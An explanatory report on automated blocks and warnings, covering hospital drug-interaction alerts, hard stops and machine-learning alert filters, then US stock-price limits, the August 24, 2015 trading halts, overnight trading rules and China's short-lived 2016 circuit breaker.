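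Villa Zapata and colleagues describe a similar effort in the United States, in which a panel identified alerts of little clinical importance. The panel's changes reduced the number of interaction alerts, but the study did not fully assess their effect on overrides or patient safety.

### Adding facts about the patient

Many incorrect alerts would disappear if the software used information the hospital already has. A rule for candesartan and spironolactone could check the latest potassium result and interrupt the doctor only if it was high, rising or missing. The rule could also check the dose. In Erlangen, 28 of the alerts that pharmacists considered wrong in content concerned products with very little potassium, such as a laxative, given alongside drugs that raise potassium.

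For the blood thinner alerts in Leuven, the missing fact is whether the patient will take both drugs at once. The overrides that pharmacists reviewed suggest that a rule checking for overlap could have removed up to about 17,500 alerts, or 45% of the very severe ones. The reduction would be smaller if doctors often ordered the new drug before cancelling the old one. Van De Sijpe and colleagues recommend such a rule but have not reported a trial of it.

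To judge an allergy alert, it helps to know whether the patient has taken the drug safely before. In Alabama, 70% of alerts concerned a drug that the patient had previously received, and in 52% the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that hospitals could suppress between 52% and 70% of allergy alerts. The lower figure is much safer, because in the other 18% the patient had received the drug only before staff recorded the allergy, and that dose may have caused the reaction. Even suppressing 52% means assuming that those patients tolerated the drug, because a record that a nurse gave it doesn't show that they did.

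These are all estimates from past records. None of the three hospitals has reported how many alerts remained after such a change, or whether any patient was harmed because an alert was missing.

### Asking for a reason and adding a pharmacist

Requiring a reason for each override is meant to make the doctor think, and it leaves a record for others to check, but it does not reduce the number of alerts. Doctors in Leuven had to type a reason and a password and still overrode 88.2% of very severe alerts, so any deterrent effect must have been modest.

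The reasons recorded for overriding alerts are often unreliable. Wright, McEvoy and Aaron (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug–drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found 177 different reasons available across ten sites, many of which had nothing to do with interactions. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors in Saudi Arabia overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts, most often saying that they would monitor the patient. Slight and colleagues examined 121 appropriate overrides in which the doctor had promised to monitor the patient and found that the doctor did so in only 43 (35.5%).

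Some drug combinations, such as candesartan with spironolactone, are safe only if somebody monitors the patient's potassium. The software cannot predict whether this will happen when the doctor orders the drugs. It could instead check a week later and alert the doctor only if no potassium result has arrived, which would let the order go through and still catch missed tests. Slight and colleagues set similar deadlines when they reviewed the records, such as one week for the transplant drug tacrolimus and two weeks for the heart drug digoxin.

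In Leuven, a pharmacist does a similar check after the order. Reviews of 14,320 overrides led to 453 recommendations, about one for every 32 reviews, and doctors followed 79.2% of them. The service, which also screens for other problems, takes half of one full-time post. Patients could receive a first dose before the review, and no pharmacist does reviews on Sundays, so the service is better suited to dangers that build up over days than to immediate ones. Van De Sijpe and colleagues did not measure how many injuries it prevented.

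Pharmacists also find problems that the alerts miss. In Erlangen they intervened 244 times for 150 patients, and 158 of the interventions (65%) did not come from an alert. Doctors accepted 92% of all the interventions. Nobody tested whether the modules the hospital had switched off would have caught some of the 158, so it is unclear whether it had switched off too many.

### Filters that learn from data

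Newer systems use machine learning to flag orders. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes one, MedAware, used at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the centre's old rules, and its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes.

The last figure must be a rate per alert. If it were a total, a hundredth of the alerts would have caused eight times as many changes, making each alert 800 times as likely to cause one. That is possible only if doctors had acted on fewer than about one in 800 of the old alerts. As a rate, the figure implies that the total number of changes fell by about 92%. Some of the lost changes were probably unnecessary, but others may have protected patients, and the comparison does not show how many did.

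In a study at two academic medical centres in Boston, MedAware issued 10,668 alerts. Reviewers checked a random sample against patients' charts and judged 79.7% clinically valid, a much higher share than in the studies of fixed rules. The existing software would not have produced 68.2% of the alerts, so MedAware detects some different errors as well as filtering the old warnings. A review of issued alerts cannot identify the dangerous orders that the system missed.

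Other recent work is at an earlier stage. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, tested machine-learned MedGuard alerts prospectively but without a comparison group, and some of the researchers again worked for MedGuard's maker. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) describes HELIOT, a prototype that reads doctors' notes on past reactions and takes earlier tolerance into account. In a test on invented patients, it made fewer errors than conventional rules. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (2026), the model flagged significantly more interactions in intensive care patients than a rule-based checker did. Its specificity was lower, meaning that it more often flagged combinations that the checker passed. The researchers used the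 checker as a point of comparison, not as the truth, so some of the extra warnings may have been right.

Some filters use doctors' responses to learn which alerts to hide. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that single-site studies have shown this to be feasible. The method treats an override as a sign that the alert was useless. In Nanji and colleagues' hospital, about 40% of overrides were inappropriate, and a filter trained on the overrides there would have learned to hide kidney alerts that doctors were wrong to ignore. Training it on reviewed overrides would avoid this, but someone would first have to review several thousand.

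## Hospital drug alerts that stop an order

A hard stop is an alert that the doctor cannot override alone. If it wrongly blocks an order, the patient can go without the drug for days. In 2006 Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began a randomised trial of an alert that made it nearly impossible to prescribe two particular drugs together. They checked whether doctors stopped prescribing the combination and whether any patient missed a treatment because of the block.

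### Two drugs that some patients need together

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is an antibiotic. The antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin in the body, so a previously correct dose becomes too strong and may cause bleeding. Warfarin carries a risk of bleeding even at the right dose. *Comparison of warfarin therapy clinical outcomes following implementation of an automated mobile phone-based critical laboratory value text alert system* cites early reviews that reported major bleeding in 1.7% to 3% of patients a year. In a statement from Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, Strom called this pair one of the very few drug interactions that research has shown to matter.

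Some patients who need warfarin also need the antibiotic to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that occurs almost only in people with weakened immune systems, such as patients with HIV or cancer. The antibiotic has substitutes. *Comparison of breakthrough rates of Pneumocystis jirovecii pneumonia in adults with malignancies* describes one of them, pentamidine, as an option for patients who cannot tolerate the antibiotic. But about 300 patients a year at the university's hospitals still received both drugs, according to Penn Medicine.

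According to Strom and Schinnar's *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011), the software refused an order for warfarin or the antibiotic if the patient was already taking the other drug. It displayed a message that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Doctors ordering warfarin were supposed to stop the antibiotic first, and those with an urgent need for the antibiotic were supposed to phone the pharmacy. Doctors could also bypass the block without a call by entering prevention of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia as the reason for the antibiotic, but they did so for only seven alerts.

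The message gave no instructions for a patient who had to stay on the antibiotic and also needed warfarin. The doctor could still have phoned a pharmacist, but would have had to think of doing so without being prompted.

### The effect on prescribing

The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals, nearly all of them doctors in training, and analysed 1,971. Half worked with the block and the other half under the existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned anyone who had prescribed both drugs. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* gives the number of orders in each group.

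| | Block | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 985 | 986 |
| Orders for either drug | 4,203 | 4,623 |
| Alerts, or orders that would have caused one | 194 | 148 |
| Patients concerned | 52 | 44 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 57.2% | 13.5% |

After adjustment for differences between the clinicians, the block cut the odds of reordering by 88% (plausible range 67% to 96%). Few soft alerts have nearly as large an effect, since doctors commonly override about nine in ten of them. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

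The ten-minute measure is crude. A doctor who phoned the pharmacist and got the drug that way would probably have counted as a success for the block. A doctor who obeyed the message by stopping the antibiotic, and then ordered warfarin again, may have counted as a failure. The second error could be common, because 78 of the 83 reorders in the block group were for warfarin. The comparison also puts the pharmacists at a disadvantage, because their calls may often have come more than ten minutes after the order. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the block changed what doctors did next, but weaker evidence about how many patients took both drugs.

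### Four delayed treatments

The university's ethics board had at first doubted that the trial was ethical, because it was so sure the block would work that it seemed wrong to withhold it from half the clinicians. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers check every month for unintended consequences. They found four in the block group:

- one patient waited three days for the antibiotic;
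- a critically ill patient did not receive suitable preventive treatment with it;
- one patient went without warfarin for a day;
- another went without warfarin for three days.

The board considered these serious enough to end the trial in February 2007, after six of the planned seven months. The hospitals continued the pharmacists' calls.

The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, so Penn Medicine reported that nobody was harmed. Strom, however, told HealthExec that the block had caused harm. They differ over whether putting patients in danger counts as harm. The block endangered four patients, but as far as anyone could tell, no injury resulted. Those four were 8% of the 52 patients whose orders it stopped, though with so few patients the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

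The researchers concluded from the patients' records that these patients had needed the drug, so the blocked treatment was better than the fallback. But the treatment was conventional. Doctors routinely give this antibiotic to prevent pneumonia, and the block's designers had written an exception for that purpose. They apparently meant it for patients like the critically ill one who missed preventive treatment, but the exception helps only if the doctor uses it.

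The main weakness was probably that the software did nothing more after refusing an order, so a busy doctor could move on to the next patient and forget the order. A pharmacist who calls the doctor knows both drugs and can agree on a plan at once.

### The bleeding that nobody counted

The researchers looked for delays every month but did not count the bleeding that the block prevented. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, and that finding out would require reviewing the patients who went on to receive both drugs.

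Even a careful count would probably have settled little, as a rough calculation shows. If the effect on alerts carried over to patients, the block spared about 52 × (0.572 − 0.135) ≈ 23 people the combination. Suppose that warfarin alone causes major bleeding in 3% of patients a year, that the antibiotic makes bleeding ten times as likely, and that patients take the two together for two weeks. The added risk for each patient is then

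3% × (14/365) × 9 ≈ 1%,

and the block would have prevented about a quarter of one major bleed. The tenfold increase and the two weeks are invented figures, and hospital patients probably bleed more often than average. But even if the true benefit was four times as large, it amounted to one bleed, which chance could easily hide in a trial of this size.

The board could therefore see four delays but no benefits from the block. Its decision to end the trial early was still reasonable, since the hospitals lost little by returning to the method they already had for catching the combination. But the early end does not show that the block did more harm than good.

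### What the reviews add

In 2018, Powers and colleagues at Yale University reviewed 32 articles on hard stops. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, 79% to 88% of the studies found an improvement, depending on the outcome measured. Four studies compared hard stops directly with soft alerts. Hard stops worked better in three, and the fourth, on reminders to renew orders for physical restraints, found no difference. None of the four compared how often patients came to harm.

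The review also describes how staff evade hard stops. In one hospital, a hard stop required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note, so some stopped using that type of note. In another, the researchers suspected that users entered false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. Doctors who had to complete a pain assessment often clicked through it by the fastest route, even when this produced contradictory records. False entries are worse than an ignored alert because later decisions by people or software may rely on them.

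Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts of all kinds. Alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them, but only 11 reported patient outcomes, and 7 of those found a benefit. Only three of the 13 randomised trials reported patient outcomes. One was the Philadelphia trial, which the review classes as a success for prescribing but not for patients. If that trial had measured only prescribing, the block would have been reported as a success.

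### When a hard stop becomes a soft alert

A hospital that changes its software may lose its hard stops. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had blocked the most dangerous drug pairs outright, but the commercial system it adopted in 2015 could only warn about them. In its outpatient clinics, doctors' acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8%. The two systems used different lists of pairs, but even for the three pairs that the old system had blocked most often, doctors accepted only 16% to 22% of the new system's alerts.

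*High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) covers a year of overrides in a new commercial system, including overrides of alerts for drug combinations that had once been hard stops. Doctors overrode 87.3% of the alerts for these former hard stops, the highest-severity group, and 95.8% of the alerts for other high-priority interactions. Reviewers then judged every override in the first group and a sample from the second.

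| Type of alert | Overrides | Reviewed | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest severity | 193 | 193 | 0.5% |
| Other high-priority interactions | 15,125 | 371 | 68.7% |

The study's overall figure of 45.4% appropriate doesn't represent all overrides, because the reviewers examined every override in the small group but only about one in forty in the large one. When the two groups are weighted by their actual sizes, about 68% of all overrides were appropriate.

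Using criteria set in advance, reviewers judged only one of the 193 highest-severity overrides appropriate. This seems to strongly support restoring the hard stops, and Edrees and colleagues called for firmer warnings on these drug pairs. But if the criteria reflected the same expert opinion that had made the pairs hard stops, the reviewers could have accepted few overrides as justified.

Injuries are a better test. Patients received the drug after 423 of the 564 reviewed overrides, and reviewers found 29 adverse drug events, about 7 per 100 such cases. Villa Zapata and colleagues cite this study's rates of 9.4% after inappropriate overrides and 4.3% after appropriate ones. Reviewers therefore found no injury after most inappropriate overrides.

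That does not make a hard stop wrong, because the doctor can't know beforehand which patients will be injured. By the formula for when a veto pays, blocking at a 9.4% risk is worthwhile if an adverse event is at least

(1 − 0.094) / 0.094 ≈ 10

times as bad as losing the drug. At 4.3% the ratio is about 22. A ratio of ten is easy to reach when the danger is a fatal heart rhythm and another drug works nearly as well, but not when the danger is a passing rash and there is no good substitute. The calculation also flatters the hard stop, since it assumes that the replacement drug injures nobody.

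In a smaller study, *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017) reviewed 43 overridden alerts for contraindicated pairs (drugs that doctors should not combine) and found no adverse drug events. With only 43 cases, the true rate of these events could still be as high as about 7%, so the two studies are compatible.

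### Where hospitals use hard stops, and the exceptions they allow

A hard stop is easiest to justify when waiting does little harm. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital laboratory that blocked repeat orders for more than 1,200 tests unless the doctor phoned to ask for one. Doctors phoned about only 3% of the blocked orders, and the laboratory avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, not counting the doctors' time. Some of the other 97% may have been useful tests that doctors gave up to avoid the call, but the earlier result was usually available, so the loss was probably small.

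A hospital may also have to enforce a limit that it did not choose. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* reports that administrators used alerts in the record system to apply the state's legal limits on opioid prescriptions. Some described settings that prevented doctors from exceeding those limits. If such a block stops a prescription that the patient needs, the problem may be the law, which the hospital cannot fix by adjusting its software.

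For dangerous drug pairs, the evidence supports a hard stop only where justified exceptions are very rare and a substitute is available. Exceptions for warfarin with the antibiotic are not that rare. Where exceptions are more common, a hospital can slow overrides without preventing them. Leuven's password is one example, and Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) describe a similar arrangement at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. In Powers and colleagues' review, staff accepted hard stops more readily where designers had involved them and quickly revised the blocks in response to complaints. Researchers in one study attributed good acceptance to the block appearing rarely.

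Software at two Australian hospitals ends an antibiotic order after five days unless a doctor renews it. Doctors can switch this limit off for any order. Galimam, Panozzo and colleagues (2022), in *"Antibiotic hardstop" on electronic prescribing*, compared 100 patients with serious chest infections before the change with 100 after it. The average course of antibiotics became two days shorter, but the hospitals introduced electronic prescribing at the same time, so the limit may not have caused the whole reduction.

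The limit took effect for 34 of the later patients. Doctors had meant to stop the drug for 12 of them. The other 22 needed more treatment, and for 2 of these it lapsed by mistake, once for 24 hours and once for 48. Galimam and colleagues found no injury from either lapse. As in Philadelphia, the patients lost treatment because nobody acted after the software had stopped it. Low weekend staffing and a computer failure that forced the hospital back to paper charts contributed. The researchers propose that the software remind the team before an order expires, particularly ahead of a weekend. A reminder the morning after a refused order might have cut the three-day delays in Philadelphia to one day.

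## Price limits on individual US stocks and funds

US stock exchanges also use a hard stop, but it normally lasts only minutes. The limit up-limit down rule prevents trades in a stock or fund at prices too far from its recent average. A veto is wrongful if the blocked trade would have moved the price towards its fair value. Fair value is usually a matter of opinion, but a fund's price can be compared with the value of what the fund owns.

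The rule is a response to the crash of May 6, 2010. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, evaluated it for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. They report that in 20 minutes that afternoon, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their starting levels. The exchanges cancelled those trades and, from June 2010, paused trading in a stock if its price moved 10% within five minutes. These circuit breakers reacted to completed trades, so a single erroneous trade could halt trading in a stock. The present rule, which the exchanges phased in from April 2013, checks the prices that buyers and sellers quote and blocks such a trade before it happens.

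### How the limits work

The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. It changes only when a new average differs from it by at least 1%, and no sooner than 30 seconds after the last change. The limits are a fixed percentage above and below the reference price. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the percentage is 5% for Tier 1 securities (large companies' stocks and heavily traded funds) and 10% for most others. Shares priced at $3 or less have wider limits.

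Suppose a large company's stock has a reference price of $25. Its limits are

$25 ± 5% = $23.75 and $26.25.

A wave of selling uses up the buy orders, until the lowest price any seller asks is $23.75 and the highest any buyer offers is $23.50. Nobody may trade at $23.50, and the stock enters a limit state. Unless buyers take or sellers withdraw all the shares on offer at $23.75 within 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops on every exchange for five minutes. The exchange that lists the stock then reopens it with an auction, which matches buy and sell orders at a single price.

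If the company is still worth $25 and the sellers have merely outrun the buyers, the veto saves somebody from selling too cheaply. If news has just reduced the company's value to $22, the same veto is wrongful. In general, if P is the last price, B the blocked price and V the fair value, a veto is wrongful when

|B − V| < |P − V|.

With P at $23.75 and B at $23.50, the blocked trade would have widened the gap to fair value from $1.25 to $1.50 in the first case and narrowed it from $1.75 to $1.50 in the second.

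The rule does not use an estimate of V. The 15 seconds give missing buyers time to return. In 2025, only 11.1% of the 97,195 limit states ended in a pause. After a pause, the auction lets the price move if the security's value has changed, so when the reopening works, G in the earlier formula is little more than the value of trading five minutes sooner. Reopenings often failed on August 24, 2015.

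### The morning of August 24, 2015

That Monday began with heavy selling in Asia. The SEC staff later described the US morning in a research note, whose summary appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. SPY, the most actively traded fund that follows the S&P 500 index of large companies, opened 5.2% below Friday's close. By 9:35 it was down 7.8%, and by 9:40 it had climbed back above its opening price. In the minutes after the open, trading volume was above normal by more than 400% for large funds and more than 800% for small ones. The number of fund shares that traders were offering to buy or sell near the current price had fallen by more than 90%.

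SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 (83%) were in exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that trade like stocks, and 220 were in other securities. *Traders, Start Your Engines*, from the fund industry's association, ICI, gives a total of more than 1,300. The staff's figure is better because it comes from the regulator's own analysis and its two parts add up to the total.

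The 1,058 halts affected only 327 products, an average of 3.2 halts each, while 80% of such products had none. According to ICI, some halts came within a minute after a security opened or reopened.

The strongest sign of wrongful vetoes is that 60% of the halts, or about 770, came while prices were rising from their lows (Nadig, 2015, *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*). After a pause, the reopening price became the new reference price, so a fund that reopened too low had limits centred on the wrong price. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $25 a share, but panic selling has pushed its price to $20, where it reopens. At the time, limits in the first 15 minutes of the day were twice their usual width, or 10% for a heavily traded fund, so nobody could pay more than $22, even though $24 would still have been less than the holdings were worth.

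NYSE Arca, an exchange that listed only exchange-traded products, also limited how far the price in a reopening auction could be from the last price. SEC staff found that this narrow range slowed the rebound and may have caused further halts, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*.

For example, if the auction range were 5%, a fund that last traded at $20 could reopen at no more than $21, which would set its upper trading limit at $23.10. Buyers would bid the price up to that limit, nobody would want to sell at that price, and a new pause would begin. If the last trade was at $23.10, the next auction could reach $24.26, and the trading limits would then include $25 for the first time. After 9:45, when the trading limits narrowed to 5%, the same recovery would have taken two extra pauses instead of one. NYSE Arca conceded in the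 Federal Register (2015) that its range had been too narrow.

ICI argued that the rule had halted trading properly and that the problem was the reopening, which each exchange handled differently. Nadig expected the SEC to reconsider whether limits should apply equally to rises and falls, and welcomed this because most investors worry only about falls. But mistaken surges also do harm, because buyers overpay. The upper limit was too tight for the rises on August 24 because the reference prices were too low, and a better reference price would fix that without removing the limit. The limits still apply to both rises and falls.

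### Checking a fund against its holdings

A fund that owns $24 million of stock and has issued a million shares has a net asset value of $24 a share. If it trades at $20 and the rule blocks a purchase at $22.50, the veto is wrongful by the definition above, because the purchase would have narrowed the gap to fair value from $4 to $1.50. This calculation isn't possible for a company's stock, so funds are one of the few cases where we can check whether a blocked action was better, as well as harmless.

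The check needs current prices for the holdings, and that morning many were out of date. By 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 stocks it listed. The published index mostly used prices from each stock's main exchange, so it still included Friday's closing prices for stocks that hadn't opened there, and it never showed a fall of more than 5.2%. SPY's fall of 7.8% therefore looked excessive. But SEC staff valued SPY's holdings using trades on all exchanges and found that they had fallen 8%, so SPY had followed them closely.

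Other funds really did trade too low. QQQ's price fell well below the value of its holdings, and late openings cannot explain the discount because QQQ holds only companies listed on Nasdaq, all of which opened on time. Nadig reports that QQQ's discount was as large as that of IVV, an S&P 500 fund.

WisdomTree's *ETFs Reflecting on August 24 One Year On* reports that the company's own fund of Japanese stocks traded in an orderly way although Tokyo was closed, because traders could start from known closing prices. In its account, some funds of US stocks did worse because repeated halts left the market unsure what those stocks were worth. Blocking trades in one security can thus remove the information that traders need to price another.

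If every halt during a rise was wrong and every halt during a fall was right, the rule's precision that day was 40%. The true figure could be lower, since some of the falls reflected real losses of value, or higher, since some rises may have overshot. The SEC staff did not classify the halts as right or wrong, which would require knowing the blocked price and the value of the holdings at the moment of each halt.

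### Which funds paused

Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, examined 1,569 exchange-traded funds for the SEC and found that 302 (19.2%) had paused. This is fewer than the staff's 327 because it excludes other kinds of exchange-traded product. Gerig and Murphy then studied 926 funds in detail, excluding those that multiply an index's gains and losses and those with gaps in their trading records. Of these, 231 paused, and 78% of the 231 had their first pause in the opening 15 minutes, when the limits were twice their normal width.

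They ranked the funds on each characteristic and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter.

| Characteristic | Chance of a pause, top quarter against bottom quarter |
|---|---|
| Daily returns that closely follow the S&P 500 | 21 times as high |
| Jump in trading volume that morning | 7 times as high |
| Drop in available orders that morning | 5 times as high |
| Share of the fund that normally changes hands each day | One third as high |

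Funds that follow the whole US market are the obvious thing to sell for anyone who wants to get out of stocks quickly. Their trading volume jumped more and their available orders fell more, but these differences explained only part of the link with the index.

A fund's size, usual dollar trading volume, volatility and usual supply of orders did not consistently predict pauses. The heavily traded Tier 1 funds paused more often than the rest (28% compared with 20%), presumably in part because their limits were half as wide. Sorting funds by their usual trading therefore did little to prevent wrongful pauses on an abnormal morning.

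Gerig and Murphy also used four factors to perfectly separate 20 very similar US stock funds into those that paused and those that did not. The fair values of such funds should move almost together, so this difference, like the QQQ discount, suggests that the price swings often came from trading conditions.

### False triggers in thinly traded securities

On ordinary days, the rule stops trading mostly in smaller companies. The Operating Committee's figures for 2025 give these daily averages for securities priced above about $3.

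| Type of security | Usual limit | Number of securities | Pauses per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies' stocks | 5% | 1,013 | 0.4 |
| Heavily traded funds | 5% | 1,308 | 0.4 |
| Other companies' stocks | 10% | 4,434 | 30.6 |
| Other funds, excluding leveraged ones | 10% | 2,471 | 1.4 |

The rule was well over ten times as likely to pause trading in a smaller company's stock as in a large company's, even though the smaller company's stock had price limits twice as wide. When cheaper shares are included, the rule produced about 43 pauses a day across nearly 10,800 securities, so even if every pause were wrongful, it would rarely interrupt trading in any particular security.

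Moise and Flaherty had found the same imbalance in 2014, and also that prices tended to return to their pre-pause limits after a pause. Many pauses therefore began with a temporary shortage of orders rather than a change in value. In those cases, it was right to block a trade at the extreme price, but pausing all trading for five minutes also stopped people who would have traded at a sensible price.

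Other vetoes were wrong because the rule used an inaccurate reference price. If a stock did not trade in the opening auction, the rule used the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest asking price. Suppose a small company's stock closed at $20 yesterday, and today the only bid is $8 and the lowest asking price is $20.50. The midpoint is $14.25. At the opening width of 20%, the limits are $11.40 and $17.10, so the rule blocks a trade at yesterday's price. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) summarises the exchanges' analysis, which showed that most pauses occurred in securities with no opening trade and that the midpoint often gave a skewed reference price.

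A data fault can have the same effect. In June 2024 the system that publishes the limits sent out incorrect ones, which halted trading in some stocks on the New York Stock Exchange's markets. The exchange said in a statement carried by Markets Media that it was separating the erroneous halts from the correct ones.

The evidence that the rule prevents bad trades is fairly weak. Moise and Flaherty found that Tier 1 securities had fewer pauses than under the earlier circuit breakers, but other securities had more, and cancelled trades did not fall overall. They used cancelled trades as a proxy for clearly erroneous ones, but people also cancel trades for other reasons, so the study could have missed a real benefit.

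### Changing the reference price and the reopening

The exchanges corrected the opening reference price first. Since July 2016, they have used the previous closing price as the reference for a stock with no opening trade. In the example above, the limits become $16 and $24, and a trade at $20 can proceed.

Pauses then became less likely in securities with no opening trade, but long straddle states became more likely. In a straddle state, either the best bid or the best asking price is outside the limits and the other is inside, so the rule blocks trading on one side only. A straddle state has no time limit. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that the SEC hired, counted an average of 141 straddle states a day that lasted at least five minutes between August 2014 and December 2016. Thirty securities had them on more than 200 of the 609 days.

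No trades took place in over 75% of these long straddle states. Nobody may have wanted to trade, in which case the rule did no harm, or the rule may have stopped people who wanted to trade. In 39% of cases, the gap between the bid and ask prices was wider than the permitted range. The SEC's economists took this as a possible sign that the limits were too narrow for such securities.

The exchanges then changed how trading resumes. *Strengthening U.S. equity*, NYSE's assessment of August 24, proposed wider limits at reopening, longer halts when buy and sell orders remained out of balance, and common auction procedures. In January 2017, the SEC approved an amendment on reopenings. The new rules also ended periods when a security could trade without limits, according to Global X, a fund issuer.

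Cboe's *Auction Collars* gives the current price range for the auction after a pause. The limit that triggered the pause moves outwards by 5%, and the opposite limit stays the same. If buyers had pushed the fund in the earlier example to its $22 upper limit, the auction could match orders at up to $23.10. The range now extends from the price buyers had already reached, so an auction can always continue a recovery instead of pulling the price back towards the last trade.

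In April 2019 the SEC made the rule permanent, after almost seven years as a pilot. The limits no longer double at the start of the trading day, but they still double in the last 25 minutes for Tier 1 securities and for other shares priced below $3.

According to the SEC, the exchanges unanimously proposed in 2023 to move nearly all exchange-traded products into Tier 1, which would have cut the limit for thinly traded funds from 10% to 5%. The SEC rejected the proposal in September 2024, and the Federal Register (2024) sets out the tiers that remain in force. A narrower limit would have caught mispriced trades sooner, but it would also have been easier to hit by accident in a fund with few orders.

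### April 2025 and trading at night

April 2025 is a better test of the revised rule than March 2020, when market-wide halts interrupted trading on four days. After President Trump announced new tariffs on April 2, the S&P 500 fell 11.5% by April 8, then rallied on April 9 when he paused most of the higher tariffs, according to SIFMA's *Monthly Market Metrics and Trends* (2025).

Going by the daily averages, funds priced at $3 or more had roughly 450 pauses in all of 2025, compared with 1,058 in exchange-traded products on August 24, 2015 alone. The number of funds had also more than doubled since then. April 2025 therefore cannot have had pauses on the scale of that day in 2015.

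The 15-second wait also seems to have helped, since only about one in twenty limit states in heavily traded funds between 9:45 and 3:35 led to a pause. These funds averaged 6.4 limit states a day during those hours but had none on at least nine days in ten, so nearly all of the year's 1,600 or so must have come on a few turbulent days. The tariff announcements are the most likely cause.

The amendments can't account for all of the improvement, since the fall in April 2025 took several days, while in 2015 SPY lost most of its 7.8% before the market opened. The Operating Committee found no need to adjust the limits after 2025, though pauses across all securities rose by 22.5% from the year before. It based this on how often the limits were triggered, which does not show how many blocked trades were at fair prices.

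The newest change concerns overnight sessions, which exchanges were due to begin at 9 p.m. on December 6, 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Trading at those hours, so far done through brokerages and private venues, made up only 0.8% of the total in the second quarter of 2026. With so few orders, limits of 5% or 10% around a five-minute average would probably cause many false triggers.

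The SEC therefore approved a looser, temporary version in August, described in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). This version uses two reference prices, the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m., and sets the limits 20% below the lower one and 20% above the higher one. If a stock closes at $50 and falls to $44 on poor results that evening, its limits are $35.20 and $60. Using only the close would put the lower limit at $40, less than 10% below the latest price.

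Reaching a limit at night does not start an automatic pause, so no auction follows to let the price move past the limit. If another company offers to buy this one for $70 a share at 10 p.m., nobody can trade above $60 until the overnight limits end at 4 a.m. The listing exchange may halt the stock but cannot reopen trading in it before the session ends. The exchanges chose 4 a.m. because companies often publish results before the market opens, and limits based on the previous day would keep prices from adjusting to those results. The exchanges will collect data on the overnight sessions before proposing a permanent rule.

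## Trading halts for a whole stock market

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in every stock when a share index falls by a set percentage from its previous close. It blocks trades at any price, unlike the limits on single securities, which block trades at extreme prices. A market-wide halt therefore always stops some harmless trades, such as a pensioner's sale of a few shares to pay a bill.

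US exchanges adopted the first such rule after October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6%. *Critical Market Crashes* gives the main argument for it. A pause allows brokers time to reach their clients, take new instructions and collect more collateral from those who have borrowed to invest, and allows buyers time to find out what has happened and place orders. A presidential commission added that markets had in effect halted anyway in 1987, through chaos and system failure, and that a planned halt was better. However, some countries with strict circuit breakers, such as France and Israel, had some of the largest losses in that crash.

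### China's four days

China's securities regulator introduced a circuit breaker on Monday, January 4, 2016, after a turbulent 2015. The breaker tracked the CSI 300, an index of 300 major stocks listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A move of 5% in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day.

The index reached both limits on the first day. After the pause, it fell to the second limit in seven minutes, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016), and trading volume rose to its highest of the day. A broker described investors rushing to get out.

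On Thursday, January 7, trading paused at 9:42 a.m. and ended for the day around 10, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market's plunge* (2016). The World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016) counts 14 minutes of trading, in a market that normally trades for four hours a day. About 12 minutes came before the pause and two after it. BOFIT (2016), a Bank of Finland research institute, reported that the regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening and said it had amplified volatility. The rule had lasted four trading days and closed the market early on two of them.

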